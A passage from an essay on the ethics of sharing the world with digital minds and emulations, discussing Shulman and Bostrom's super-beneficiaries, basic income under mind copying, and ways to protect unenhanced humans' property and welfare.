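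Parents would face pressure to enhance their children. Public funding for enhancement would reduce the gap between rich and poor families, but it would also make refusing look like neglect. Schools could protect children whose parents refuse by continuing to teach them well, at a pace that suits them, but schools could not stop the best jobs from going to enhanced people.

Money could replace some of what the unenhanced lose, but a basic income becomes fragile once minds can be copied. Suppose a country spends $1 trillion a year to give each of its 50 million residents $20,000. If 950 million emulations gain the same right and the budget stays fixed, everyone gets $1,000. Emulations might manage on that if their hardware was cheap enough, but Ruth's brother would not. Sharing by need could be worse for him. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month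 might run ten digital minds for a year, so the same energy would do far more good for digital minds. The comparison would not hold for the first emulations, because 10,000 chips at about a kilowatt each use as much power as 100,000 human bodies.

Shulman and Bostrom call beings that get more well-being out of resources than any human could "super-beneficiaries", and they list the ability to multiply quickly as one way for digital minds to qualify. *Questions about and Objections to “Sharing the World with Digital Minds”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses an individual who has a stronger claim with a group that has more members. If emulations outweigh Ruth's brother only because there are so many of them, limits on copying can protect him without implying that any of them counts for less than he does. Those limits would not be enough if each emulation could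 benefit far more than he can.

In that case he would need some special protection, and Shulman and Bostrom think this could be compatible with treating digital minds as equals. Societies already support people with unusually expensive needs, such as the elderly and the disabled. If digital minds made the world economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would give biological humans a hundred times today's entire output and leave almost everything for the digital minds. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, perhaps 10%.

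Making such a promise last is much harder. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their usual rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose an upheaval wipes out people's property once a century on average. Someone who lives for eighty years has a 45% chance of avoiding it. If the minds that run society experience five years for every one of theirs, the chance falls to about 2%.

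One way to secure the promise to protect the unenhanced would be to create a large majority of digital minds who want to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering a mind's preferences to guarantee its consent is objectionable in itself. For emulations it clearly would be, because it would rewrite the values of people who already exist, which is the brainwashing on Bradley and Saad's list. It would be fairer to choose volunteers who already cared about protecting the unenhanced and leave their values alone, even though they, like any voter, could later change their minds.

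Minds that began as human would at least have unenhanced relatives. Ruth would want her brother to be safe even if he contributed nothing to the economy, and as long as millions of emulations had relatives like him, they would be unlikely to vote to take everything from unenhanced people. This protection would probably weaken as the relatives died, especially if most emulations were copies of a few people. Self-interest might last longer. Even today's fastest emulations will be slow and old-fashioned beside next year's, so they also have reason to want rules that stop quicker minds from taking the property of slower ones. But the emulations might write those rules to protect only each other. Ruth's brother would be safer if a single law covered both his savings and theirs, because emulations couldn't then take his savings without weakening the protection of their own.
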